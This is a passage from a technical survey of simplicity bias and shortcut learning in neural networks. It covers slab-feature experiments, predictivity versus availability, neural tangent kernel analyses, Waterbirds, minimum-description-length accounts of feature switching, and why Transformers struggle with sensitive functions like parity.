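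Randomising the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing. Randomising all 49 slab features at once had no effect, even on the networks' confidence. The result was the same with 249 slab features and a hidden layer of 2,000 units. The networks could learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple feature and left the amount of data unchanged.

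Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images. Each picture in their MNIST-CIFAR data has a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, and a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck. They trained four image networks on 50,000 of these pictures, and all four relied on the digit alone. One of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained only on the photographs. Even so, randomising the vehicles had essentially no effect on the outputs of networks trained on the joined pictures.

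On new data from the same source, ignoring the vehicle doesn't lower accuracy, because the digit always predicts the label. To test whether the preference could also lower ordinary test accuracy, the team made the simple feature unreliable. For 10% of the examples, they drew its value at random from the gap around zero, regardless of the label. A classifier that uses only this feature has to guess on those examples and gets half of them wrong, so its accuracy is 95%. The other features had seven slabs each and still predicted the label perfectly.

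Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers reached 98.4% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data and 94.0% to 94.9% on the test data, but still used only the simple feature. Their high training accuracy suggests that they memorised most of the exceptions, as the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues did. The researchers had tuned step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and had checked that the same amount of data was enough to learn the slabs perfectly. Simplicity bias therefore lowered these networks' test accuracy by five percentage points, even without distribution shift.

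The preference also makes networks easy to fool. To mislead a classifier that combined all the features, an attacker would have to alter many of them. The trained networks used only one, so the researchers could find a single small change that flipped the predictions for most inputs. In the data with five slabs, 99.6% of this change fell on the simple feature, and in the joined pictures 99.3% fell on the digit. Averaging several independently trained networks did not solve the problem, because every network had learned the same feature.

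### Why the slabs lose

Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. In their data, one input is simple, another has three slabs, with one class at 0 and the other at −1 and +1, and the rest are noise. After a small number of gradient steps, the network classifies new examples almost without error. Its weights on the simple input are then roughly √d times as large as those on the slab input, where d is the number of inputs, and the slab weights have hardly changed from their random starting values.

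The first gradient steps explain much of this. The simple input is positive for one class and negative for the other, so raising its weight lowers the error immediately. The slab input averages zero in both classes, so a small increase in its weight helps on some examples and hurts on about as many others. The slabs become useful only after the network combines several hidden units. By then the simple input has removed most of the error, which leaves little gradient for learning the slabs, an effect called gradient starvation.

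This account leaves open whether the network would start using the slabs if it trained for longer. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, studied the end of training for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and the cross-entropy loss. Their theorem assumes that training converges, and it covers any number of features that vary independently within each class. If a single cut can separate the classes on only one feature, and the gap on that feature is wide enough, then the network's final output depends on that feature alone.

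Relying on the simple feature alone is consistent with the drift towards a large margin, even though a boundary that used every feature could stay further from the examples. The network maximises its margin for a fixed size of weights, and the weight needed to bend the boundary around the slabs would increase the margin more if it were put on the simple feature. In the solution of Morwani and colleagues, all the hidden units point along that feature, half in each direction.

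The same team looked for this pattern in ordinary photographs, where nobody can list the features in advance. They searched for a small set of directions in the input that determined a network's output. If such a set exists, the network will respond to an image that combines those directions from one photograph with everything else from a second as it does to the first photograph. They found such sets for networks trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and on pictures of land and water birds. A second network could still classify the images well without those directions, so the first had left useful information unused.

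### Represented or used

Randomising a feature shows whether a network's answer depends on it, while a decoder shows whether the hidden units contain information about it. The two tests can give different results because later layers may not use information that earlier layers pass on, as happened in the networks that Vasudeva and colleagues trained on digits and vehicles.

Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), applies both tests to MNIST-CIFAR. Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network, then swapped the two digits in the test images while keeping the labels. Nearly every answer became wrong, whereas swapping cars and trucks had almost no effect. The network did not use the vehicles when trained with the Muon optimiser either.

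Yunis then tested whether the middle layers still encoded the vehicle. A linear decoder that read the middle layers of five such networks together distinguished cars from trucks with 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 69% for networks from later rounds of training, in which Yunis had blocked the directions that earlier networks relied on most. Yunis warns that both figures are probably too high, because the decoder was almost as large as the network and could have learned part of the task itself.

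So the networks do encode something about the vehicle, but this is only a weak reply to Shah and colleagues. Their claim was about the networks' outputs, and Yunis's exchange test confirms it. The 65% score also doesn't show that the networks learned anything about vehicles from training. Hermann and Lampinen found that untrained networks, with random weights, preserve much of the input, so some of the information may have been present before training and survived it.

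In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with bit strings, decoders could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label. They could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and more powerful decoders barely helped. Even when it wasn't, individual bits of the hard half could be read with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept the bits but had not combined them into the feature.

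The share of a network's activity that a feature accounts for is also a poor guide to how much the network uses that feature. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network with a separate output for each of two features, so that it had to compute both. The easy feature was a copy of one input bit, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The network got both right on every new input. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the last hidden layer could be predicted from each feature's value.

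The easy feature, a copied bit, accounted for far more of the variation in the network's activity than the hard one, parity. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew fastest while the network was learning parity. A plot of the two main directions of activity showed one cluster for each value of the copied bit and no sign of parity. Anyone who judged the network by this plot would wrongly conclude that it computed only the easy feature.

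Part of the gap came from the order in which the network learned the features. The gap narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on parity first. It closed only when they also counted every pattern of the four parity bits as part of the hard feature, because a network can compute parity from such patterns in many ways. The bias towards easy features appeared in several kinds of network, but some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task reversed it.

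### Predictivity and availability as separate controls

Shah and colleagues could not make a slab feature slightly easier or harder to learn, because it differs from a simple feature in kind. In the theory of gradient starvation, a feature's "strength" is adjustable, but it combines how well the feature predicts the label with how easily the network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated these two properties in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, calling them predictivity and availability, and built a generator of artificial data that can adjust each one separately.

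The generator first picks a label y, which is +1 or −1, and then two numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. These follow bell curves with means yμ_s and yμ_c and a spread of 1. Within each class the two numbers have a correlation σ, which the researchers usually set to 0.6. The best guess from either number alone is its sign, so predictivity is the probability that the sign matches the label:

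ρ = Φ(μ),

where Φ(μ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below μ. A predictivity of 0.85 requires a mean of about 1.04, and 0.90 requires about 1.28.

The second step hides the two numbers in an input x with 100 entries:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c.

The vectors w_s and w_c have length 1 and random directions, and the factors α_s and α_c control availability. Doubling α_s makes the shortcut twice as prominent in the input but leaves its relation to the label unchanged. The generator can also make a feature less available by passing it through a random multilayer network, which the classifier then has to undo. The researchers call this nesting.

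To measure what a trained classifier relies on, they tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c that covered all cases evenly. With ŷ equal to 1 when the classifier predicts the positive class and 0 otherwise,

reliance = (2/n) ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| ),

where the sums run over the n grid points. A classifier that follows only the shortcut scores 1, one that follows only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. The shortcut bias is then

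shortcut bias = reliance of the trained model − reliance of the optimal classifier.

### When a shortcut is worth using

The formula subtracts the optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut because ignoring the shortcut would often be a mistake. A shortcut helps predict the label as long as new data resemble the training data. If the core feature's value is close to zero, it provides little information about the class, and a strong value of the shortcut can reasonably determine the prediction.

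For data from this generator, the most accurate classifier possible predicts the sign of

(μ_s − σμ_c) z_s + (μ_c − σμ_s) z_c.

Suppose the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90. If the two are independent within each class (σ = 0), their weights are nearly equal, at 1.04 and 1.28. A classifier with these weights is right 95.0% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone. A designer who cared only about data from the same source would therefore want the network to use the shortcut heavily.

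With the usual correlation of 0.6, the two features tend to be wrong on the same examples, so the shortcut adds less. The weights become 0.27 and 0.66, and accuracy is 90.7%. The shortcut's weight reaches zero when its predictivity is about 0.78. Below that, the weight is negative because the shortcut is more informative about the noise it shares with the core feature than about the label, and subtracting it cancels some of that noise.

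A positive reliance score therefore does not prove that a learner is faulty. Shortcut bias measures only how far a classifier's reliance on the shortcut exceeds what the training distribution justifies. Even an optimal classifier can fail after a distribution shift if the shortcut stops matching the label, so shortcut bias does not measure how badly a classifier will fail. By this standard, the networks that Shah and colleagues trained were clearly faulty, because they relied on an unreliable simple feature when the same data contained perfect ones.

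### What increases the shortcut bias

Hermann and colleagues trained fully connected networks on sets of 3,200 examples, with the core feature's predictivity fixed at 0.90. When the shortcut was as predictive as the core feature, the networks favoured whichever was more available. They could still favour a less predictive shortcut if it was available enough. One trained network had a shortcut bias of 0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1.

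When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was 64 times as available as the core feature, the bias toward the shortcut grew as the researchers added layers. When the two features were equally predictive and the shortcut was 32 times as available, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than networks with linear units. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias. As expected, when both features had the same amplitude, networks were biased toward the less deeply nested one.

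The networks in these experiments minimised squared error, which has a definite minimum. Puli and colleagues base their explanation of shortcuts on the endless growth of the weights under cross-entropy, so that explanation cannot apply here.

The team also turned the two numbers into images, with a circle for the shortcut and a square for the core feature. Each number set the colour of its shape, and the shape's area set the feature's availability. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as it grew, even though the circle's size did not change how informative its colour was. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour predicted the label less well. This may be one reason image classifiers so often use backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object does.

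### The neural tangent kernel account

To explain why nonlinear units matter, Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel, the theory of very wide networks that Mingard and colleagues compared with SGD. If f(x) is a network's output, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = Σ_w (∂f(x)/∂w) (∂f(x′)/∂w),

with the sum over all the weights w. It measures how much a small training step on the example x′ changes the output for x. In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights change. In an extremely wide one with suitable starting weights, each weight moves so little that K stays practically constant, and one can work out the result of training from K and the data.

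The calculation splits the labels into components called eigenfunctions. An eigenfunction φ is a pattern of outputs that the kernel only rescales:

λφ(x) = ∫ K(x, z) φ(z) p(z) dz,

where p(z) is the distribution of the inputs and the number λ is the eigenvalue. With squared error, the remaining error in each component shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size and t the training time. The network learns components with large eigenvalues first.

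For a linear network, the kernel is simply the product x·x′. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Hermann and colleagues use

K(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ h(u), with h(u) = (u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))/π,

where u is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. They derived the function that each network learns, changed the availability of one feature slightly, and calculated how far the learned function moved. If a change to feature 1 has more effect than the same change to feature 2, the network depends more on feature 1.

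In the linear network the two effects are always equal, whatever the availabilities, so it has no availability bias. In the ReLU network they differ. The difference is zero in the first eight derivatives and appears in the ninth, where it is proportional to a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂². Here a₁ and a₂ are the availabilities of the two features, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the means that set their predictivities. The direction of the bias is

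sign[ (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂) ],

where +1 means a bias towards the more available feature and −1 a bias towards the less available one.

Each product aμ is the typical size of a feature's signal in the input, and the network depends more on the feature with the larger product. If both features are equally predictive, this is always the more available one. With predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.90 for the core feature, the network depends more on the shortcut once a_s/a_c exceeds 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24. If the shortcut's predictivity drops to 0.75, it has to be 1.9 times as available as the core feature, and at 0.60 about 5.1 times.

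These thresholds depend on several approximations. The theory covers only networks with one extremely wide hidden layer, so it does not explain the effect of depth. Hermann and colleagues replaced h(u) with a simpler curve, 0.265(1 + u)², which has roughly the same shape. Their kernel also lacks a term in Morwani and colleagues' formula for a network that trains both layers.

They also assumed that the examples of each class lie close together. The worked example fits this assumption badly, because a feature with tight clusters would predict the label almost perfectly, rather than 85% or 90% of the time. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The ratio of 1.24 suggests that modest differences in availability can matter, but it is not a threshold to expect in a real network.

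### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds, the best-known test of shortcuts in photographs, uses partly artificial images. Its creators cut birds out of one collection of pictures and pasted them onto land or water scenes from another. In the usual version, 95% of the water birds appear over water and 95% of the land birds over land, so the background can serve as a shortcut. Because the birds and backgrounds come from separate collections, researchers can combine them in any proportion.

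Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 1,200 of these images. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99, varied the background's, and tested the networks on two sets of images, one in which the background matched the bird and one in which it did not. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy rose on the first set and fell steeply on the second. The accuracy of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the best possible use of both features, changed far less.

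Suppose the bird matches the label 99% of the time and the background 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the bird and 9 to 1 in favour of the background, which combine to 11 to 1 for the bird. The best classifier therefore follows the bird every time. The background would be equally informative only if it also matched the label 99% of the time.

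The team found a similar excess in the CelebA photographs. Networks predicting whether a face was labeled "attractive" relied on smiling, the competing feature, more than its predictivity justified.

Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background and the smile are more available than the features the networks were supposed to learn. This is almost true by definition, since availability covers whatever makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity warrants, including the difficulty of learning to recognise birds from 1,200 pictures. When a network's identification of the bird is uncertain, the background is useful evidence, and the calculation above does not account for that uncertainty.

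Their next experiments are more informative because they altered the background directly. They enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background, turned it grey, blurred it or covered it with noise. Each change made the networks rely more on the bird and improved accuracy on pictures with an unsuitable background. Enlarging the bird makes the core feature more available and the shortcut less available, but the other changes affected only the background. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was also sensitive to such changes, although pretraining helped.

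### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

The kernel can also provide a measure of availability for images that no generator produced. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, write the values of a feature on the training images as a list g of +1s and −1s and define its availability as

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖).

This number is large if the feature lies mostly along the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, which the network learns first. The researchers tested the measure on MNIST digits with a small patch in the corner. The patch's availability increased as they enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

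Lim and colleagues then measured availability in a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds and CelebA. On both datasets, the shortcut scored higher than the true label. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by looking for a rule that matched the network's predictions, so the comparison could confirm the theory more easily than refute it. They also acknowledge that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

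Their mathematical results concern linear networks, for which Hermann and colleagues had found no availability bias. Lim and colleagues describe the training data as a set of clusters. Large clusters hold the typical examples, such as water birds over water, and small ones hold the exceptions. If the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions, the trained network's weight along the direction of cluster k has the size

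w_k = π_k m_k / (V + π_k m_k²),

where π_k is the share of the examples in that cluster, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within the clusters.

Suppose one cluster holds 90% of the examples and another 10%, both at a distance of 1. If V is 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the large cluster has about five times as much influence. If V is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, almost the same. To simplify their calculation, Hermann and colleagues assumed that each class is tightly clustered, which removes the effect of cluster size. Lim and colleagues point out that real images are widely scattered. In a small experiment with a ReLU network, the boundary tilted towards the larger clusters only when the clusters were spread out.

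The formula applies to squared error, so this effect also occurs without the drift towards a large margin. Lim and colleagues also examined the squared-output penalty that both Pezeshki and colleagues and Puli and colleagues had used against shortcuts. As the penalty grows, the boundary of a linear network approaches the one that squared error produces, which still favours the large clusters. Controlling the margin can reduce the use of a shortcut without eliminating it.

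The two kernel studies contradict each other less than they seem to. The weights w_k describe the linear function with the lowest squared error on the training distribution, so a linear network that learns them would show no shortcut bias when compared with the best linear classifier. The network would still misclassify many water birds over land, because such birds were rare in training and errors on them added little to the squared error.

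## How the amount of data decides between a simple and a predictive feature

A two-part code describes a model and then corrects its mistakes. A longer but more accurate model shortens the total code only when there are enough labels. If 5% of the birds in a training set appear on the wrong background, a rule that classifies birds by background needs 50 corrections for 1,000 pictures and 5,000 for 100,000, while a description of water birds stays the same length.

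Marty and colleagues turn this idea into a theory of which feature a network will use. They treat the network as if it minimised the length of such a code for its training labels.

### A fixed cost and a cost per label

Even the best possible predictor may leave some uncertainty about the labels, which adds the same number of bits whatever the model. Without that constant, the expected length of the code is

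L(p) + N × e(p).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model p, and N is the number of training examples. The excess bits per label, e(p), is how many more bits each label takes on average to encode with p than with the best possible predictor. Suppose the whole input determines the label, but a model uses only one feature, which matches the label 95% of the time. Its excess is about 0.29 bits per label. If the feature matched the label only 75% of the time, the excess would be about 0.81 bits.

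As N grows, the total for each model rises in a straight line that starts at L and has slope e. If model 2 is more complex than model 1 but predicts better, their lines cross at

N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (e₁ − e₂).

Suppose a model that uses a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and has 0.30 excess bits per label. A model that uses a core feature takes 800 bits and has an excess of 0.05. A complex model that also uses details of the places where the data came from takes 5,000 bits and has an excess of 0.01. The table gives each model's total in bits.

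| Training examples | Shortcut | Core feature | Environment-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 350 | 850 | 5,010 |
| 3,000 | 950 | 950 | 5,030 |
| 20,000 | 6,050 | 1,800 | 5,200 |
| 105,000 | 31,550 | 6,050 | 6,050 |
| 500,000 | 150,050 | 25,800 | 10,000 |

The core feature overtakes the shortcut at 750/0.25 = 3,000 examples, and the complex model overtakes the core feature at 4,200/0.04 = 105,000.

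### Why more data can end the window as well as begin it

Between 3,000 and 105,000 examples, the shortest code uses the core feature. Below 3,000, it uses the shortcut, which makes too few mistakes to justify a model that takes 750 more bits to describe. The switch from the shortcut to the core feature is the familiar case in which more data makes a classifier more robust.

A large amount of data can also lead a network to rely on features that fail in new settings, though this effect is less familiar. Suppose the training images come from several hospitals, each hospital's scanner leaves its own faint pattern, and a certain shadow indicates disease at only some of the hospitals. A network that recognises the scanner can interpret the shadow correctly, so it will predict better than one that uses only the signs of disease common to all hospitals. This improvement carries over to new patients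 at the same hospitals, but at a new hospital, relying on the scanner doesn't help or makes predictions worse. With few examples, the improvement is too small to justify the bits needed to describe all the scanners, so the preference for simplicity keeps the network relying on the common signs. With enough examples, even an improvement of 0.04 bits per label adds up to more bits than the description takes, and the preference shifts to the network that recognises the scanner.

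Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of data can work like a penalty on complexity. This depends on there being a range of data sizes where the learner uses the core feature. If the core feature in the example required more than about 4,300 bits, its line would never be the lowest, and the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to the complex model at about 17,000 examples.

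The theory also gives a reason for pretraining. A network that has already learned about birds from other pictures needs fewer additional bits to recognise them. If pretraining lowered the number of bits needed for the core feature from 800 to 300, the first switch would come at 1,000 examples instead of 3,000.

### Measuring a model's cost by how fast it learns

To predict a switch between features, one has to know how many bits it takes to describe a trained network. Writing out the weights is useless for this because a million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, while encoding all 60,000 MNIST training labels directly takes only 199,000 bits.

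Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, avoided this problem with prequential coding, which never transmits the weights. The sender and the receiver both start with the inputs, the same untrained network and the same training procedure, including the random seed. The sender transmits the first few labels directly. Both sides then train the network on those labels and use its predictions to encode the next batch, which takes fewer bits if the predictions are good. They repeat this, retraining each time on all the labels sent so far, until the receiver has every label and can train the same final network as the sender. For MNIST, the whole transmission took 4,100 bits with a network that reached 99.5% accuracy on test images.

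Some of these bits are due to the network's poor predictions early on. To estimate the model's cost, Marty and colleagues add up how much worse each prediction was than the final network's prediction for the same label:

L(p_N) ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ p_N(yᵢ|xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ|xᵢ)].

Here pᵢ is the network trained on the labels before the i-th, and p_N is the final network. On a graph of bits per label against the number of examples, the sum is the area between the learning curve and its final level. If the first 100 labels take 1 bit each, the next 400 take 0.5 each and every later label takes 0.1, the model takes 100 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.4 = 250 bits. A model that reaches its final level after fewer examples takes fewer bits.

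All the transmitted bits encode labels, so it isn't obvious that some of them measure the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction but calls it a crude estimate without a rigorous basis. Yang, Shi and colleagues supply part of that basis in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026). They prove that the expected sum is at least the description length of the trained weights, in a code suited to the training algorithm, if the final network fits the training labels almost perfectly. That condition probably fails for a feature that predicts the label only part of the time.

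The estimate can also be too high. Blier and Ollivier found that a large network may overfit the first few examples and predict the next ones worse than chance, which lengthens the code. One of their networks for CIFAR-10 needed about 1,000 images before its predictions shortened the code for new labels, and 5,000 before this made up for the extra length at the start. That extra length counts towards the estimate, although it reflects overconfidence more than the complexity of what the network eventually learned.

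### Is "simple" just another word for "quickly learned"?

In this account, parity is complex. A short program can compute it, but a network needs many examples to learn it, so its prequential code is long. The length of a feature's code also depends on the learner, and may differ between architectures. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) therefore defines the information in a data set relative to a learning algorithm. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that a complete code would also have to include the learning algorithm. That part is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect comparisons between features for a single network.

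If simple means quickly learned, then saying that networks learn simple features from few examples is true by definition and explains nothing. The compression account avoids this circularity by using separate measurements of each feature to make testable predictions about what happens when several are present. In the example above, a network that could use only the core feature, and guessed until it learned it, would need roughly 840 examples. When the shortcut is also available, the account predicts that the network will keep using it until 3,000 examples. It also predicts that the switch will come later if the shortcut becomes more accurate, even though the core feature is as easy to learn as before.

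*What they do when in doubt* (2020) had already used description length to compare how strongly a learner prefers each of two candidate rules, and recommended it partly because it reflects the speed of learning. Marty and colleagues add the dependence on N.

### Coloured digits with watermarks

To test their predictions, Marty and colleagues coloured the handwritten digits of EMNIST, a larger dataset related to MNIST, and trained networks to tell whether a digit was below 5. Each image belonged to one of two environments. In the first, images labelled "5 or more" were red and the others green, and in the second the colours were reversed. Some images also had a watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels down the right-hand edge. Each environment had its own set of watermarks.

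The first scenario had no useful watermark, and three quarters of the images came from one environment. Colour therefore matched the label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always matched it. The theory predicts that networks will use colour when they have few examples and shape when they have many.

In the second scenario the environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time. A network could always be right by recognising the environment from the watermark and combining that with the colour, but it had to learn 100 random patterns first. Here the theory predicts that networks will first use shape and later abandon it.

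To estimate how complex each feature was, the team shuffled all the others among the images, trained networks on the result and added up the excess bits. They also considered partly trained versions of each model, such as one that had learned only the rough outlines of the digits. They then trained ordinary networks on the unshuffled data at many values of N and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each feature in the test images. In both scenarios, the networks changed their main feature at about the predicted value of N. In the second, their reliance on shape peaked at intermediate values and then declined, as the theory of the window predicts.

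The team repeated the comparison with different amounts of noise and with 1 to 100 watermarks per environment. The correlation between predicted and observed switch points was 0.976, and most predictions were close to the observed values. As predicted, networks switched away from a feature sooner when it was noisier. According to the theory and the paper's main text, a larger set of watermarks delays the switch away from shape, although a figure caption in the paper gives the opposite effect.

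This is good evidence that the account works for these images, though the correlation may overstate how well. It combines both scenarios, and if their switches happen at very different training set sizes, that difference alone would raise the correlation. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the images were only 32 × 32 pixels. Larger experiments would take a lot of computation because every point on a learning curve requires training a new network.

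The candidate models used separate sets of features, so the theory predicts that a network will drop one feature completely when it adopts another. The real networks changed gradually and used both features near the switch point. In ordinary photographs, many features overlap and each predicts the label only a little, so there may be no single dominant feature and no clear switch point.

### Evidence from a different measure of complexity

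*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off, but with complexity measured by description length instead of learning speed. In one task, a Transformer saw a sequence of balls drawn from one of D urns and had to predict the next ball. It could memorise the contents of all D urns and work out which one it was seeing, or estimate the proportions from the balls drawn so far. Memorising is more accurate on the training urns but takes longer to describe as D grows, while estimating works for any urn. For intermediate values of D, the Transformers behaved much like the estimating method early in training and later moved towards memorising, similar to the switch away from shape in the coloured digits.

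The researchers measured complexity by writing out each method as code and data and compressing the files. Their formula for the balance between the two methods matched the networks' behaviour, with correlations of 0.98 or more on three kinds of task. This weakens the charge of circularity, because the size of a compressed file does not depend on how fast a network learns. But the team fitted three of the formula's constants to the networks' predictions, and one of them rescales the complexity. That constant was smaller for wider networks, which memorised sooner. The advantage of the more accurate method also grows more slowly than N in the fitted formula, whereas Marty and colleagues assume it grows in proportion to N.

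### Networks that ignored a perfect feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, networks relied on a simple feature that was 95% accurate and ignored 49 slab features that each predicted the label perfectly. This looks like a counterexample, because the same amount of data was enough to learn the slab features on their own.

The numbers are compatible with the compression account. The simple feature determines the label for 90% of the examples and gives no information about the other 10%, so its excess is 0.1 bits per label. (This is less than the 0.29 bits above because the feature's value shows which examples are uncertain.) The training sets with seven slabs contained 40,000 examples, so switching to the slabs would have saved at most 4,000 bits. Suppose a network needs n examples to learn the slabs alone and guesses until then. The slabs then add about n bits, so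 the switch comes at roughly 10n examples, when the saving of 0.1 bits per label exceeds n bits. We know only that n is below 40,000, because the slabs could be learned from that many examples. If n is between 4,000 and 40,000, there were enough examples to learn the slabs alone but too few for the slabs to give the shorter encoding.

These networks reached high training accuracy by memorising most of the doubtful examples, but memorising 4,000 random binary labels adds about 4,000 bits to the model, so the total description is no shorter. In the experiments where the simple feature was also perfect, its excess was zero, so no amount of data would give the slabs an advantage.

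The other possibility is that n was below 4,000 and training failed to reach the shorter description. Gradient starvation is a plausible cause, because memorisation would remove much of the error that the simple feature leaves.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment could measure n by prequential coding, with the simple feature shuffled, and then train the same networks on data sets well below and well above 10n examples. If the networks began to use the slabs near the predicted size, they had lacked data. If they still ignored the slabs far above that size, the problem was in training. In that case, one could start from a network that already used the slabs and continue training it on the full data. If it kept using them, the shorter description would be a stable solution that training from random weights had missed.

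Paren has done something close to the first part of this with parities. In data with two parity features of different sizes and accuracies, both feedforward networks and Transformers always used the better one when they had at least 80,000 examples. This supports the compression account. The results are more complicated for data with one perfect parity and five weak features, each right 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network could learn a 16-bit parity when it was the only feature. When the data also had weak features of 4 or 6 bits each, the networks mostly failed to use the perfect parity if it had 10 bits or more, though they fit about 99.9% of the training labels.

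Paren attributes this to a lack of data, but a rough calculation suggests there was enough. If the weak features make independent errors, all five together leave about 0.87 bits of uncertainty per label, so the perfect feature would save nearly 7,000 bits on 8,000 examples. Paren's Transformers could learn a parity on 14 bits from 2,400 examples when it was the only feature, which suggests that describing it takes very roughly 2,400 bits. By that estimate, using a parity on 10 bits should have saved far more bits than it added.

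The weakness of the estimate is that a parity is easier to learn alone than alongside other features. Adding five weak features of 4 bits each lengthens the input from 10 bits to 30, which raises the number of ways to choose the five bits that matter from 252 to 142,506. The perfect feature may therefore be much harder to learn from the full data than alone. Marty and colleagues account for this by shuffling the other features instead of removing them, which keeps the input the same size.

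Paren also trained on new examples at every step, so the models could not memorise examples and had no shortage of data. The feedforward networks then did better throughout, as expected if they had lacked data before. The Transformers often did worse, even with 100,000 training steps. Their difficulty was at least partly in the training itself, which more varied data can slow down.

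## How Transformers, feedforward and recurrent networks differ in what they prefer

Given an endless stream of new examples from Paren, the feedforward networks improved and the Transformers often got worse at the same task. Architecture therefore affects which features a network learns. Researchers have compared three designs in particular.

A feedforward network processes the whole input at once through a series of layers. Each input position has its own weights, so the network has to learn about every position separately. A recurrent network reads the input one item at a time and updates a fixed-size memory after each. The usual version, the LSTM (long short-term memory), also learns what to keep in that memory and what to erase. A Transformer processes all positions of a sequence in parallel, with the same weights at each. Its attention layers update every position with a weighted average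 of information from across the sequence, and they compute the weighting from the input.

### The lean towards low sensitivity

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared Transformers with LSTMs on strings of bits. They measured each function's sensitivity as the average fraction of single-bit flips that change its output, which is 1 for parity and about 0.5 for a random function. When they drew the weights uniformly from −10 to 10, most Transformers computed functions with very low sensitivity. The LSTMs' functions were more sensitive, though still less so than a random function. With standard initial weights, both kinds of network had low sensitivity, but the Transformers' was lower.

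The difference remained after training. The team gave random labels to 1,000 strings of 40 bits and trained both kinds of network until they made no errors. Sensitivity rose in both during training, but the Transformers ended up with less sensitive functions. Random labels follow no rule, so the difference must come from the networks and how they train.

The researchers then compared two parity tasks on 40-bit strings, with 30,000 training examples each. LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while Transformers struggled to fit even the training data. When only four of the 40 bits mattered, Transformers learned the rule, whereas LSTMs fitted all the training data but scored about 50% on new strings. Transformers still labelled every new string correctly when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong, although some began to memorise the errors if training went on much longer.

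Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly account for this success. The tasks may suit different architectures. A recurrent network can compute full parity by storing only whether the number of ones so far is odd. For the four-bit version, it must also track its position to identify which bits to include. The contrast also depends on length, since both architectures could learn both kinds of parity on strings of up to 20 bits.

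### Why sensitive functions are hard to reach

Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a Transformer by hand that computes parity, but they could not find such a solution by training. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain this difficulty in training by the loss landscape, meaning how the error varies as the weights change.

Attention averages over the n positions of the input, so flipping one bit typically changes the average by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to turn this small change into the opposite output. It can do this with large weights or with layer normalisation, which divides the activity at each position by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is close to zero, the division greatly magnifies small differences. But keeping the standard deviation that low requires finely adjusted weights, and a small random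 change to them usually removes most of the magnification.

Hahn and Rofin turn this into a theorem about sharpness, the average squared change in the output when all the weights shift slightly in a random direction. For outputs of +1 and −1, and in the limit of long inputs,

sharpness ≥ s(f)/n − (a term that shrinks rapidly as the network gets wider),

where s(f) is the sensitivity of the function. For parity, s(f)/n equals 1 at every length, which is the change one would see if every output dropped to 0. For a majority vote it is about 0.8/√n, and for a copy of the first bit 1/n, so for both functions the limit on sharpness falls to zero. Any Transformer that computes parity on long strings therefore occupies an extremely narrow valley in the landscape. Gradient descent is unlikely to find it, and random weights are unlikely to land in it.

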